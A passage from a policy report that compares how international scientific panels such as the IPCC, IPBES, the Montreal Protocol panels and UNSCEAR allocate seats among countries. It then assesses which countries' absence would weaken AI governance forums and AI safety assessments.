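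American scientists had already found another way to be nominated, through the many American universities that are registered observers and can nominate authors themselves. In March 2025, ten universities, colleges and research institutes founded the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU). The alliance nominated more than 280 people for the seventh assessment the following month, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, and another 33 in December for a report on methods of removing and storing carbon. It also raised money for travel, which the State Department used to provide.

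When the government announced its withdrawal, the alliance said that more than 70 American citizens and US-based experts would continue as authors, review editors and committee members. This figure is higher than Tandon's count of 55 people at American institutions, probably because it includes citizens who work abroad and people with other roles. The new route has kept Americans well represented among the authors, although there are fewer than in the previous assessment.

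The universities cannot replace the government in plenary, because observers do not take part in approving the text. If the United States stays away when governments approve the seventh assessment's summaries, it will lose its say over their wording. This could make agreement easier. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that significantly altered the 2023 summary. But American delegates may also have resisted some changes that others wanted, so it is hard to predict whether the summaries will become stronger or weaker.

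The IPCC's loss of money is more certain. In March 2026, Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that the American withdrawal had put the panel's budget under significant pressure. When Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session seven months later, governments had still not approved a budget for 2027.

### Ownership or dilution?

Supporters of plenary approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. Once a government has agreed to a sentence, it is awkward for its ministers to dismiss it as the work of foreign scientists. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had helped write the report, published *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) after the Berlin dispute. They opposed proposals to insulate authors from governments because they thought this would probably make the summaries less relevant to policy, and they preferred earlier and more frequent discussion between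 authors and governments. National Geographic (2014) reported their view that government approval gives the summary more weight than other technical reports.

Critics say government approval dilutes the science. Governments cut much of Robert Stavins's section on international cooperation from the summary of the 2014 report. Stavins, a Harvard economist and a coordinating lead author of the report, wrote that governments had sometimes insisted on changes for "purely political" reasons, Carbon Brief reported. John Broome, a philosopher on the same team, wrote in the philosophy magazine tpm (2014) that the technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line, was fuller and more reliable than the summary they do edit.

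The evidence that approval dilutes the summaries is stronger than the evidence that it gives governments a sense of ownership. Readers can compare a draft with the published summary to see what was removed, but they cannot observe how governments would have treated the report without approval. Approval also does not oblige governments to support the report afterwards. In 2018, a few months after the IPCC approved the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference.

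Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries for the last two assessments, and three of them (the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom) supplied about a third. For governments with few authors, approval is the main opportunity to challenge assumptions that the drafting team may not have noticed. Critics tend to assume instead that the authors' draft is neutral and that governments can only make it worse.

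In the 1990s, a draft for the IPCC's second assessment cited economic estimates that put a higher monetary value on a human life in rich countries than in poor ones. Developing countries refused to accept the draft, and governments had to hold an extra session to finish the summary. The method was common in economics, so if only economists had reviewed the draft, they might have accepted it. Without plenary approval, developing countries could have objected only after publication.

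The damage from dilution is also limited, because deleted material usually survives in the full report. Through approval, governments mainly control which findings get attention. That is a serious power, since few ministers read thousands of pages, but it is well short of censorship. A simple improvement would be to publish the authors' last draft beside the approved text, so that readers could easily see every change.

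### Why the AI reports have no approval session

Governments have no vote on the text of either of the two AI assessments, mainly so that the authors stay independent and, for the safety report, so that it can be published quickly.

Governments that can approve a report can also delay it. This is a greater risk to an annual report than the length of an approval session, since five days would not by themselves prevent yearly publication. IPCC members have argued since 2024 about when to publish. The UN panel, by contrast, must report every year under a resolution that no single government can delay.

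Findings that embarrass powerful states are also safer when governments do not have to approve them. The UN panel, for example, counted notable AI models and reported that most came from the United States and China. In an IPCC-style session, one delegation might have asked for models per person and another for a regional breakdown, since the choice could affect who ought to pay for capacity-building. If they had failed to agree, governments might have cut the numbers from the summary, as they did with the income groups in Berlin.

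Unlike the IPCC's reports, the AI reports do not go through a week in which officials from more than a hundred countries question the authors about the evidence. The UN panel presents its findings at the Global Dialogue, but governments there do not have to say which findings they accept. The United States could decline to back the 2026 safety report without having to tell the authors, in front of other governments, which sentences it considered wrong.

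Governments' lack of a final chance to challenge the text matters more for the safety report than for the UN panel. A panel member from Uganda or Pakistan can dispute a doubtful assumption while the text is still a draft. Nearly all the safety report's writers work at Western institutions, and most governments have no nominee who could object.

Both AI assessments could adopt a less intrusive part of the IPCC's procedure. After governments accept a report, the IPCC publishes the comments it received on the drafts. If Bengio's team did the same, readers could see what the American government asked for before it withdrew its support, and whether the writers agreed.

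## Representation rules in four other expert panels

The IPCC asks the people who select its authors to aim for a balance of regions, and the UN AI panel limits each nationality to two members. Neither rule fixes how many seats a region or group of countries gets. Four other expert panels have firmer rules or are trying to agree on them. IPBES, which assesses research on biodiversity, gives every region the same number of seats, and in 2025 governments chose the same approach for a new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. The panels that advise on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, balance experts from developing countries with experts from all other countries. The UN's scientific committee on radiation gives its seats to named states.

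### Five seats for every region on IPBES

IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its member governments, meeting in plenary, elect a 25-person Multidisciplinary Expert Panel. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, this panel defines the scope and methods of each assessment and selects the experts who carry it out. The panel therefore has much the same power to choose authors as the leaders of the IPCC's working groups.

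Each of the five UN regional groups has five of the 25 seats on the IPBES expert panel. Under the guidance for the election due in February 2026, governments propose candidates, each region nominates five, and the plenary elects them for three years (IPBES, 2025). If a region's governments cannot agree on five nominees, the plenary decides. Under earlier guidance, members are chosen for their personal expertise and do not represent a region (IPBES, 2017).

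Each region gets a fifth of the seats, regardless of its share of UN member states. The table compares the two shares and shows how many candidates governments had proposed by December 2017 for an election in 2018.

| Regional group | Seats | Ratio by states | Candidates by December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Asia-Pacific | 5 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 1.2 | 5 |
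| Western Europe and Others | 5 | 1.3 | 13 |

The rule favours Eastern Europe most, because that group has only 23 states sharing its five seats, a fifth of the total. Asia-Pacific has the same number of seats for 54 states, including China and India. The gap is wider by population, since Eastern Europe has about 4% of the world's people and Asia-Pacific has more than half. The Western group does much worse here than on the UN AI panel, where its ratio by states is 2.5.

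Reserving seats did not ensure that governments would find enough people to fill them. According to a notice by the IPBES secretariat, republished by the research network Ecosystem Services Partnership (2017), Asia-Pacific had three candidates for five seats and Eastern Europe had four, while Western governments had proposed 13 people. The secretariat extended the deadline by several weeks because of the shortfalls. The rules ask each region to consider the balance of disciplines and genders when it nominates its five, which a region can hardly do with only three candidates.

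Keeping people on the panel has also been difficult. According to a later IPBES document, the plenary chose alternates at its fifth session for four members who had resigned. Two of the replacements came from Eastern Europe, one from Africa, and one from Latin America and the Caribbean. The document gives no reasons for the resignations.

The equal split does not apply to report authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the expert panel selects from those nominations, according to the IPBES guide to producing assessments. The best-known IPBES report, the 2019 global assessment, had 145 authors from 50 countries when IPBES had 132 member governments, so at least 82 members had no author by that count. If a region's governments nominate few authors, even a perfectly balanced expert panel can do little except ask for more nominations.

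IPBES has gone further than the IPCC in drawing on knowledge from outside universities. Its rules of procedure define multidisciplinary work as covering different "knowledge systems" and including resource managers and other knowledge holders alongside scientists. In 2017, the plenary adopted an approach to indigenous and local knowledge under which authors hold workshops with people from the communities concerned. A Sámi reindeer herder who has never published anything could tell the authors how grazing land has changed.

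These rules govern what counts as evidence and do not reserve any seats. All 25 places on the expert panel are allocated by region, and only governments can nominate candidates. An Indigenous expert whose community is in a legal dispute with its government over land would need a nomination from that government or another in the region.

One advantage of equal regional shares is that a region keeps its seats when a large country leaves. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from IPBES and the IPCC (The Brussels Times, *EU backs 'science-based multilateralism' at chemical pollution forum*, 2026). Withdrawal would end the American government's right to propose candidates for the IPBES expert panel, but the Western group would still have five seats to fill.

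### The chemicals panel and the contested Eastern European seats

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in Punta del Este, Uruguay, on 20 June 2025. To inform the negotiations, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had compared five existing bodies, including the IPCC, in *Background Information on Institutional Arrangements of Existing Science-Policy Interfaces*. The negotiators followed IPBES in how they allocated regional seats.

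The founding text of the panel on chemicals, waste and pollution provides for an Interdisciplinary Expert Committee drawn from the five UN regional groups, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025). Its members will help to define the scope of reports and select the experts who prepare them. Governments will nominate the members, and the plenary will elect an equal number from each region, but it has not yet decided how many. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), by two scientists who represented Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry at the talks, outlines a committee with six members per region. It also argues that even 30 to 40 people probably could not cover all the subjects involved, from toxicology to the economics of waste, and suggests a register of outside specialists.

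At the start of the Uruguay meeting, developing countries asked for equal representation with developed countries on the committee. The regional formula should give them at least half the seats. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean will together have 60%, although some of the Asia-Pacific seats could go to experts from Japan.

Governments argued much more about who else could influence the committee:

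- **Policy expertise:** Many governments wanted members who understood policy as well as science. Others thought that policy belonged in the plenary. They compromised by adding "socioeconomic" expertise to the list of desirable qualifications.
- **Observers:** Some governments wanted to keep campaigners and companies out of committee meetings, to protect the scientists from lobbying. Others replied that outside experts would help countries with few specialists of their own. The plenary may set rules for inviting observers later.
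- **Donations:** Some developing countries feared that rich donors would pay only for the topics they cared about. Under the founding text, donors cannot reserve money for particular activities unless the plenary allows it.

A suggestion to let every member government watch the committee at work also failed, because opponents thought the presence of officials would make the committee more political.

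#### Two empty seats on the Bureau

The first plenary, held in Geneva in February 2026, was supposed to make the panel described in this text operational. Its tasks included electing a Bureau of ten officers, two from each region. Delegates elected Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile as chair on the first day. Two days later, without a vote, they filled seven more posts with officers from Belgium, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom.

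The two Eastern European posts stayed empty. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Czechia, Russia and Ukraine had put forward candidates, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026). Some governments wanted the plenary to vote when a region had more candidates than seats, but a few found this unacceptable. Russia was determined to avoid a vote that its candidate might lose, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026).

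If a region cannot agree on its nominees for the IPBES expert panel, the plenary decides. The chemicals panel had no agreed rule for resolving such a disagreement over its Bureau. Without one, when each region gets an equal share of seats, governments compete within their region and any of them can block the result. This makes agreement difficult in any region and nearly impossible in one where two of the candidates' countries are at war.

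The dispute over two posts helped stop almost all of the panel's other work. Colombia proposed that the panel use the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the rest of the session, which would have allowed votes. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed this, as did Russia, Brazil, Argentina and several others. They wanted the panel to finish its own rules first. Delegates went through those rules line by line for most of the week and spent hours on matters that are routine elsewhere, such as whether a head of state should sign each delegate's credentials.

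The session ended without an adopted agenda, a secretariat location, a trust fund or a date for the next meeting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 12 of 50 rules as agreed, while the Council of the European Union reported provisional agreement on 21 of 52. Most rules were therefore still open, and delegates had hardly discussed the expert committee, which will do the scientific work. The Bulletin reported that it was unclear how much of the lack of progress was due to geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to hold back research on pollution.

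#### Who gets a region's seats

Regional shares can leave a region's most vulnerable countries without a Bureau post, even when the region fills its posts smoothly. In Uruguay, the Cook Islands delegate had asked for fair representation of the most vulnerable countries. Small islands import most of their chemicals and have little capacity to deal with the waste. The two Asia-Pacific posts went to China and Saudi Arabia, both of which have very large chemical industries.

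Indigenous Peoples' representatives asked in Geneva for their own seats on the expert committee and for a separate advisory committee (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Governments have not agreed how to refer to Indigenous Peoples. Some want to name them together with "local communities", while others, including Colombia, insist on naming the two separately because Indigenous Peoples have distinct rights. The committee's seats are also divided among five regions, and a seat that belonged to none of them would break with that structure.

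The United States joined the chemicals panel during the February session, less than a month after announcing that it would leave IPBES and the IPCC. So it has not rejected every scientific panel run by governments. It may have joined partly because members had already agreed to decide matters of substance by consensus, which lets any member government block decisions it dislikes.

In October 2026, Álvarez Pérez convened an informal meeting in Bangkok to work on the rules for how the panel will operate. Under the United Nations' invitation (2026), each member could nominate up to two experts. Ninety members and the European Union took part, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026). About 120 members had attended in February (the Network gives 115 and the Bulletin 127), so roughly a quarter of them missed the Bangkok meeting.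 The organisers scheduled an online briefing for 14 December, partly for those who had not attended. The first plenary session has yet to resume.

### Two classes of country under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It treats developing countries that used little of these chemicals per person as a separate class, called Article 5 parties after the part of the treaty that defines them. Article 5 parties got more time to comply, and the other parties pay into a fund that helps them with the cost. The class contains 147 of the treaty's 198 parties, including China, India and some countries that are now rich, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

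The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel answers the parties' technical questions, such as whether a substitute for a banned refrigerant is available and affordable. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel's members may not recommend policy or judge how well a country's national plan is working. They serve in a personal capacity.

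The parties aim for about half of the experts on the panel and its committees to come from Article 5 parties. If Article 5 parties held half of the seats, their ratio by number of countries would be 0.7, and that of the other parties would be 1.9. Parties have struggled to find enough experts from developing countries. In 1995, they adopted a decision on increasing the number, which they recalled when they revised the terms of reference in 2012. In 2024, one of the panel's three co-chairs, Marta Pizano of Colombia, came from an Article 5 party. The other two were Bella Maranion of the United States and Ashley Woodcock of the United Kingdom.

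Balancing experts by class instead of by region makes sense under the treaty because a task force of the panel estimates how much money the fund will need over the next few years. A low estimate would save money for the countries that pay and leave the recipients short. An equal split between the classes gives both sides similar numbers of experts. Regional seats would not guarantee this, because Asia-Pacific includes both Japan, which pays, and India, which receives.

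#### Experts from industry

Five technical options committees do most of the detailed work, covering refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, the pesticide methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. The committees need members from industry or close to it, because the people who know whether a new gas will put out a fire in an aircraft engine are often those who make, test or install fire suppression systems.

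The committees publish a table of the expertise they have and lack, and governments use it to decide whom to nominate. Suppose the refrigeration committee had several chemists but nobody who had maintained air conditioners in very hot places. The government of Kuwait could see this in the table and nominate an engineer with that experience. She would need good English, because the committees meet and write their reports only in English.

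Instead of banning people with commercial interests, the parties make them declare those interests. Each expert signs a declaration every year, and the Ozone Secretariat publishes it. The declarations of four committee co-chairs show how common such ties are:

- Daniel Verdonik, of the fire suppression committee, is a vice president of Jensen Hughes, an American consulting firm. He states that the firm has an interest in the treaty's topics because it advises governments and companies on fire protection, including work on halon, a fire-fighting gas that the treaty controls.
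- Helen Tope, of the medical and chemicals committee, runs a consultancy in Australia that advises governments, industry and other organisations. She also belongs to the task force on the fund's needs.
- Roberto Peixoto, of the refrigeration committee, teaches part-time at a Brazilian technical university and works as a consultant on refrigeration and air conditioning.
- Marta Pizano, of the methyl bromide committee, is a consultant who often works for the agencies that implement the treaty and has dealt closely with users of the pesticide.

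Anyone can therefore look up who employs a co-chair before deciding how far to trust a report. The UN AI panel's rules do not require this information to be published. Even a published statement can lack detail. Verdonik's mentions corporate clients in general, so a delegate could not tell from it whether a particular manufacturer had paid for his firm's advice. When the parties wrote the current rules in 2012, they also took note of the IPCC's conflict of interest committee, which reviews declarations instead of leaving readers to interpret them.

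Funding also affects the balance. The treaty's trust fund pays for experts from Article 5 parties to travel to meetings, while experts from other countries depend on their employers or governments. A retired Canadian chemist with no sponsor may be unable to attend, but a company whose products are under discussion has a strong reason to send someone. The rule on classes can therefore work as intended even as the experts from richer countries increasingly come from businesses with a stake in the outcome.

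Governments have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. The panel's advice probably contributed by showing governments which uses they could end without great cost. But the treaty also included trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries, and the chemicals had few manufacturers, some of which could profit from substitutes. The treaty's success suggests that a panel with many industry experts can work, but it is weaker evidence that the panel works because of those experts.

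### Named states on the UN radiation committee

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, after fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had alarmed people around the world. The committee estimates how much radiation people are exposed to and how it affects their health. Its members are states, and each government chooses the scientist who represents it in the committee's work.

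#### Why the nuclear powers are members

The fifteen founding members included the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, the only countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then. One reason for including them was that they had many of the leading laboratories and most of the fallout measurements, some of which were secret, so a committee without them would have had little to assess. Another was that only they could stop the tests, so a report they could dismiss as the work of outsiders would have achieved little.

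The nuclear powers also had their own reasons to take part. India and other countries were calling for an end to testing, and the American and British governments found a scientific study much easier to accept. Membership gave them a say in how the committee described the danger.

France was a founding member too, five years before its first nuclear test. China joined in 1986, more than twenty years after its first test. India was also a founder, and Pakistan joined in 2011. Of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, only Israel and North Korea are not members.

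#### How other states joined

The General Assembly invites new member states to join UNSCEAR by resolution, without an election, and they keep their seats indefinitely. Membership rose from 15 to 20 states in 1973, to 21 in 1986 and to 27 in 2011.

The committee's most recent expansion took several years. Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates attended as observers in 2018, when the committee had 27 members (United Nations, 2018), and again in 2019. In 2020, the UN General Assembly acknowledged their attendance in Resolution 75/91 but noted that new members would proportionally raise the committee's operating costs, including travel. In December 2021, it invited all four to join, which brought the total to 31 members.

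Joining the committee required diplomacy as well as scientific interest. In its *EoP on Draft Resolution on the UN Scientific Committee*, Iran's Mission to the UN thanked the Australian diplomat who had steered the draft resolution to consensus, and hoped that cooperation with the committee would help to train Iranian staff and support nuclear safety. For Iran, a seat was partly a way to build expertise, most of which the founding nuclear powers already had when they joined.

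The table sorts the 31 members by UN regional group.

| Regional group | Members | Number | Ratio by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | 11 | 2.4 |
| Asia-Pacific | China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 0.9 |
| Eastern Europe | Belarus, Poland, Russia, Slovakia, Ukraine | 5 | 1.4 |
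| Latin America and the Caribbean | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Peru | 4 | 0.8 |
| Africa | Algeria, Egypt, Sudan | 3 | 0.3 |

Representation is about as uneven as on the safety report's advisory panel, where Africa's ratio is 0.4. Permanent seats are part of the cause. In 1955, most of Africa was still under colonial rule and could not be considered for membership. Founding members never have to give up their places, so newer states can gain seats only when the Assembly enlarges the committee.

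The list also leaves out some of the countries that nuclear testing affected most. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of tests, and the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested its largest bombs, are not members. Algeria, where France tested weapons in the 1960s, did not become a member until 2021. Scientists from the countries that carried out the tests have therefore had far more opportunity to assess the health effects than scientists from the places exposed to the fallout. This gives people in those places a reason to ask who checked the committee's estimates, although it does not show that the estimates are wrong.

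The committee's first reports, in 1958 and 1962, gave both sides in the Cold War the same estimates of fallout. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The shared estimates may have helped, since none of the three could easily reject figures that its own scientists had approved. But public protest and the Cuban missile crisis were also pushing them towards a treaty, so it is unclear how much the committee contributed.

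When seats belong to states, a panel can lose a country's scientist if that country's government loses interest. If the United States withdrew from UNSCEAR, the American scientist would have to leave too, whereas the two Americans on the UN AI panel stayed after their government voted against the panel's appointment.

### The four rules compared

The four panels balance their membership differently because governments expected different conflicts. The ozone treaty's parties disagreed mainly about who should pay, so they balanced the countries that pay against those that receive money. UNSCEAR's founders needed the countries that were testing nuclear weapons as members. No single division dominated on biodiversity and chemicals, and most governments could accept equal regional shares.

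Governments control nominations on all four panels, so the scientists' independence depends a good deal on who makes the final decision and who pays for their travel. The table lists both, along with the unit of balance. For the chemicals panel, it describes the expert committee as it is planned, because nobody has been elected to it yet.

| Panel | Unit of balance | Who nominates | Who decides | Who pays for participation |
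|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES expert panel | UN regional group, five seats each | Member governments propose, and each region nominates five | Plenary of governments | Voluntary trust fund for experts from developing countries; governments or employers for others |
| Montreal Protocol panel and committees | Class of party, with a target of about half from Article 5 parties | Governments, guided by a list of missing expertise | Parties appoint panel members and committee co-chairs, who appoint the other committee members | Treaty trust fund for experts from Article 5 parties; governments or employers for others |
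| UNSCEAR | Named states, 31 at present | Each member state chooses its own scientist | General Assembly decides which states are members | UN budget, including travel, with a voluntary trust fund |
| Chemicals panel's expert committee (planned) | UN regional group, equal seats, number undecided | Governments | Plenary of governments | Voluntary trust fund, not yet established |

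## Which absences change what governance achieves

Every body described so far leaves out some countries, but some absences do more damage than others. An agreement on advanced AI cannot bind most of the companies that build it if the United States stays out, whereas Eritrea's absence would barely change how much AI development the agreement covers. A scientific panel might manage without US approval, but without input from Eritrea it could miss a harm that only people there have seen.

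The table sets out the harm one might predict from each of four absences.

| Who is missing | From a political forum | From a scientific assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI state (the United States or China) or its experts | The forum's rules do not reach most developers of advanced AI | The report misjudges the newest systems, and that state's government dismisses it |
| Countries with little AI industry or their experts | The forum neglects their needs, and they do not apply its rules | The findings are wrong or incomplete for much of the world, and those governments ignore them |

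A few countries fit neither row. The Netherlands, for example, builds few advanced models but controls a vital part of the supply of chips.

### A leading AI state missing from a forum

Companies need a lot of computing power to train advanced AI, so the location of that computing power gives a rough idea of which governments could regulate the developers. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. The next table shows how much of this computing power an agreement could cover, assuming each government can regulate the machines on its own territory.

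| Who joins the agreement | UN members | Computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | 90% |
| Everyone except China | 192 | 85% |
| Everyone except the United States | 192 | 25% |
| Everyone except both | 191 | 10% |

Two governments, about 1% of the UN's members, could cover nine times as much computing power as the other 191.

Which governments must join an agreement depends on how much coverage it needs to work. Suppose governments agree that inspectors must test every advanced model before its release, but developers can escape the rule by moving to a country outside the agreement. If the rule works only when it covers at least 80% of computing power, it needs the United States but not China. If the threshold is 88%, it needs both, and at 95% it also needs countries with half of the remaining computing power. Nobody knows the real threshold, and it probably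 differs from rule to rule.

#### What the computing figures leave out

The location of a data centre does not determine who controls it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Governments can claim some authority over their own companies abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

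Richardson and colleagues' dataset contains little of China's capacity, so their 48% is best applied to the 10% of computing power outside the two leading states. If American companies run about half of that, the American government could claim some authority over roughly 80% of the world total instead of 75%. This estimate is crude because investment is an imperfect stand-in for computing power, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment. The host country also keeps its legal authority, so an American company running a data centre in Kenya might have to obey both governments.

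The total also depends on what one counts. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's data centre capacity of all kinds, well below its 75% share of the largest AI supercomputers. The 75% figure is more relevant to training advanced models, but it covers only machines that researchers know about, and some governments deliberately under-report theirs.

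Chip production depends on companies outside the United States and China. The UN panel lists three steps at which one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. An agreement between the United States and China would directly bind only Nvidia. The Dutch government could undermine a limit on chip production by letting ASML sell freely, or enforce one by stopping its exports. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, so a count of the 193 member states leaves it out.

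People use AI, supply its data and suffer from its failures in more places than they develop it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud computing that sorts countries into three groups: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that is mostly limited to running it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A government in the second group has little say over how companies train a model, but it could regulate the local data centres that run it. Even a government in the third group can decide whether its hospitals and banks may use AI.

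#### Why a small group might be enough

Theories of cooperation help explain why some people would rather negotiate with a few important states than with all 193. In a 1973 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many participants must cooperate for those who do to be better off, even if everyone else benefits without cooperating.

Suppose ten identical states are considering a safety rule. Each state that applies it gives up 4.5 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every state, itself included. If four states apply the rule, each has a net loss of 0.5. If five apply it, each has a net gain of 0.5. All ten are then better off than if nobody had acted, though it may seem unfair that the five states that didn't apply the rule gain 5 each.

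Another economist, Scott Barrett, asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) whether such groups would last, since no world government can punish a state for leaving. The group of five in the example is stable because, if one member left, the other four would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the state that left would gain nothing. A group of ten would achieve much more, with a gain of 5.5 for each state, but any member could raise its gain to 9 by leaving while the others continued. A treaty with many members therefore tends to require little of them, unless it also changes the incentives, for instance by restricting trade with outsiders.

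The political scientist David Victor applied similar reasoning to climate change in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He wanted the largest emitters to make deals in a small group first and bring in other countries later.

AI looks well suited to this approach because so few states hold most of the computing power. The United States alone could cover 75% of it. But it might refuse, partly for fear that China would catch up while American companies waited for inspectors. China's consent may therefore matter more than its 15% share of computing power suggests, because that consent could affect whether the United States accepts any limits.

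#### Three replies

One reply is that a rule Washington and Beijing wrote for their own convenience would affect people whose governments had no say in it. Oweke argues that governments consider an institution legitimate when they see it as responsive to their priorities and representative of different national conditions. Two governments could stop a dangerous model without that legitimacy, but they would probably need it to persuade other governments to adopt their testing standards.

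A second reply is that states left out at the start may be needed later. China and India initially stayed outside the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. They produced relatively little of these chemicals at the time, but their growing industries could eventually have cancelled out other countries' cuts. They joined in the early 1990s, after the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries. The case partly supports Victor, because the treaty could begin without China and India. But its members had to change the terms to bring the two countries in, and might have avoided this by consulting them earlier.

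A third reply is that governments can regulate AI where people use it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, wherever they trained the systems. The EU has at most 10% of the computing power in the UN panel's figures, but few companies want to lose its market. Chad could pass the same law, but an American company might stop serving Chad. Even the EU has hesitated. Tanner and colleagues report that it postponed the act's high-risk obligations by 16 months.

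#### Has the absence of a leading state done harm?

The predicted harm is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it directly, because no international forum has adopted binding rules for developers of advanced AI. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change may be the closest precedent. The United States never ratified it and China had no target under it, so the countries that met their targets could not stop global emissions from rising.

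The record on AI shows that attendance is not enough. Both leading states signed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, which required neither to change anything. An American executive order of June 2026 offers developers a voluntary scheme for giving the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. If the American president had gone to Geneva in July instead of sending an adviser, he would still have represented a government that did not want to bind its companies. A leading state's absence therefore matters most once that state is willing to regulate, since only then could a forum turn its consent into a rule that others can rely on.

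### Its experts missing from an assessment

No one has tested the effect of the second absence either, because both AI assessments include people who work in the United States and China. But the American government has opposed one assessment and declined to back the other, which makes it possible to see what experts contribute without their government's support.

People at American institutions made up a third of the safety report's writers, but the American government still refused to endorse it. These writers seem to have contributed a good deal of knowledge and little political support. Having many of its own scientists help write a report therefore does not guarantee that a government will accept it. The writers may still have had some effect, since American officials might have paid the report even less attention without them.

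If all the American experts had been missing, experts from other countries could have filled much of the gap, since most AI research is public and in English. China's experts might be harder to replace, because fewer outsiders can read Chinese technical and policy documents.

Companies hold the knowledge that is hardest to replace. According to the UN panel, even government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Some promising methods of checking whether a model is being honest require access to its internal workings, which developers rarely give. Even ordinary access to a model is not always for sale. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which had found security flaws in widely used software, to selected organisations.

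An American professor outside that group may know little more about Mythos than a Nigerian one. A panel could learn more by appointing a company employee, but critics have attacked the UN panel for the conflicts of interest this creates. A right to inspect the systems would help a panel get this kind of evidence more than another American member would.

### Countries with little AI industry missing from a forum

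A forum's coverage of advanced AI barely changes if countries with little AI industry stay away. The UN's advisory body found 118 states outside all seven of the initiatives it examined. If all 118 joined an agreement between the United States and China, they could add at most 10 percentage points to its 90% coverage, and probably far fewer.

Capacity featured prominently at the Global Dialogue, where ministers from countries such as Chad and the Maldives could speak, which gives some support to the prediction that absences harm the agenda. But hosts also influence which needs a forum discusses, and there is little sign so far that attendance has changed what anyone did.

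The case for including these countries is much stronger for rules they would have to enforce. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global south have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The United States and China could require their companies to block such requests. That would not stop someone from downloading an open-weight model, removing its safeguards and running it on their own computer, where the developer can neither see nor prevent the abuse. Catching that person takes police, courts and internet companies in the country where they live.

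Political deepfakes are spread just as widely. Between July 2023 and July 2024, researchers found 82 that impersonated public figures in 38 countries. At least 36 of these were countries other than the two leading AI states. An agreement between those two states could make such fakes easier to trace, but each of the other countries would still need election officials who could respond to a fake the night before a vote.

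A country could attend every session and sign every text, yet still lack the officials to apply any of them. The UN panel notes that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up. A small fund for regulators might do more to help countries apply these texts than wider attendance would, just as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

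### Their experts missing from an assessment

Climate research offers the best evidence on whether missing experts change the findings. In 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that India's rice fields released 37.8 million tonnes of methane a year, more than a third of the estimated world total from rice. Indian scientists suspected that the figure was far too high and began their own measurements in 1991.

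According to Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, about fifty researchers from 16 laboratories then took measurements at 17 sites and estimated roughly 4 million tonnes a year, about a ninth of the American figure. The researchers attributed the difference to Indian soils and farming practices, and to the method of scaling up from a few sites to the whole country. When they applied the IPCC's standard method for scaling up, their result hardly changed.

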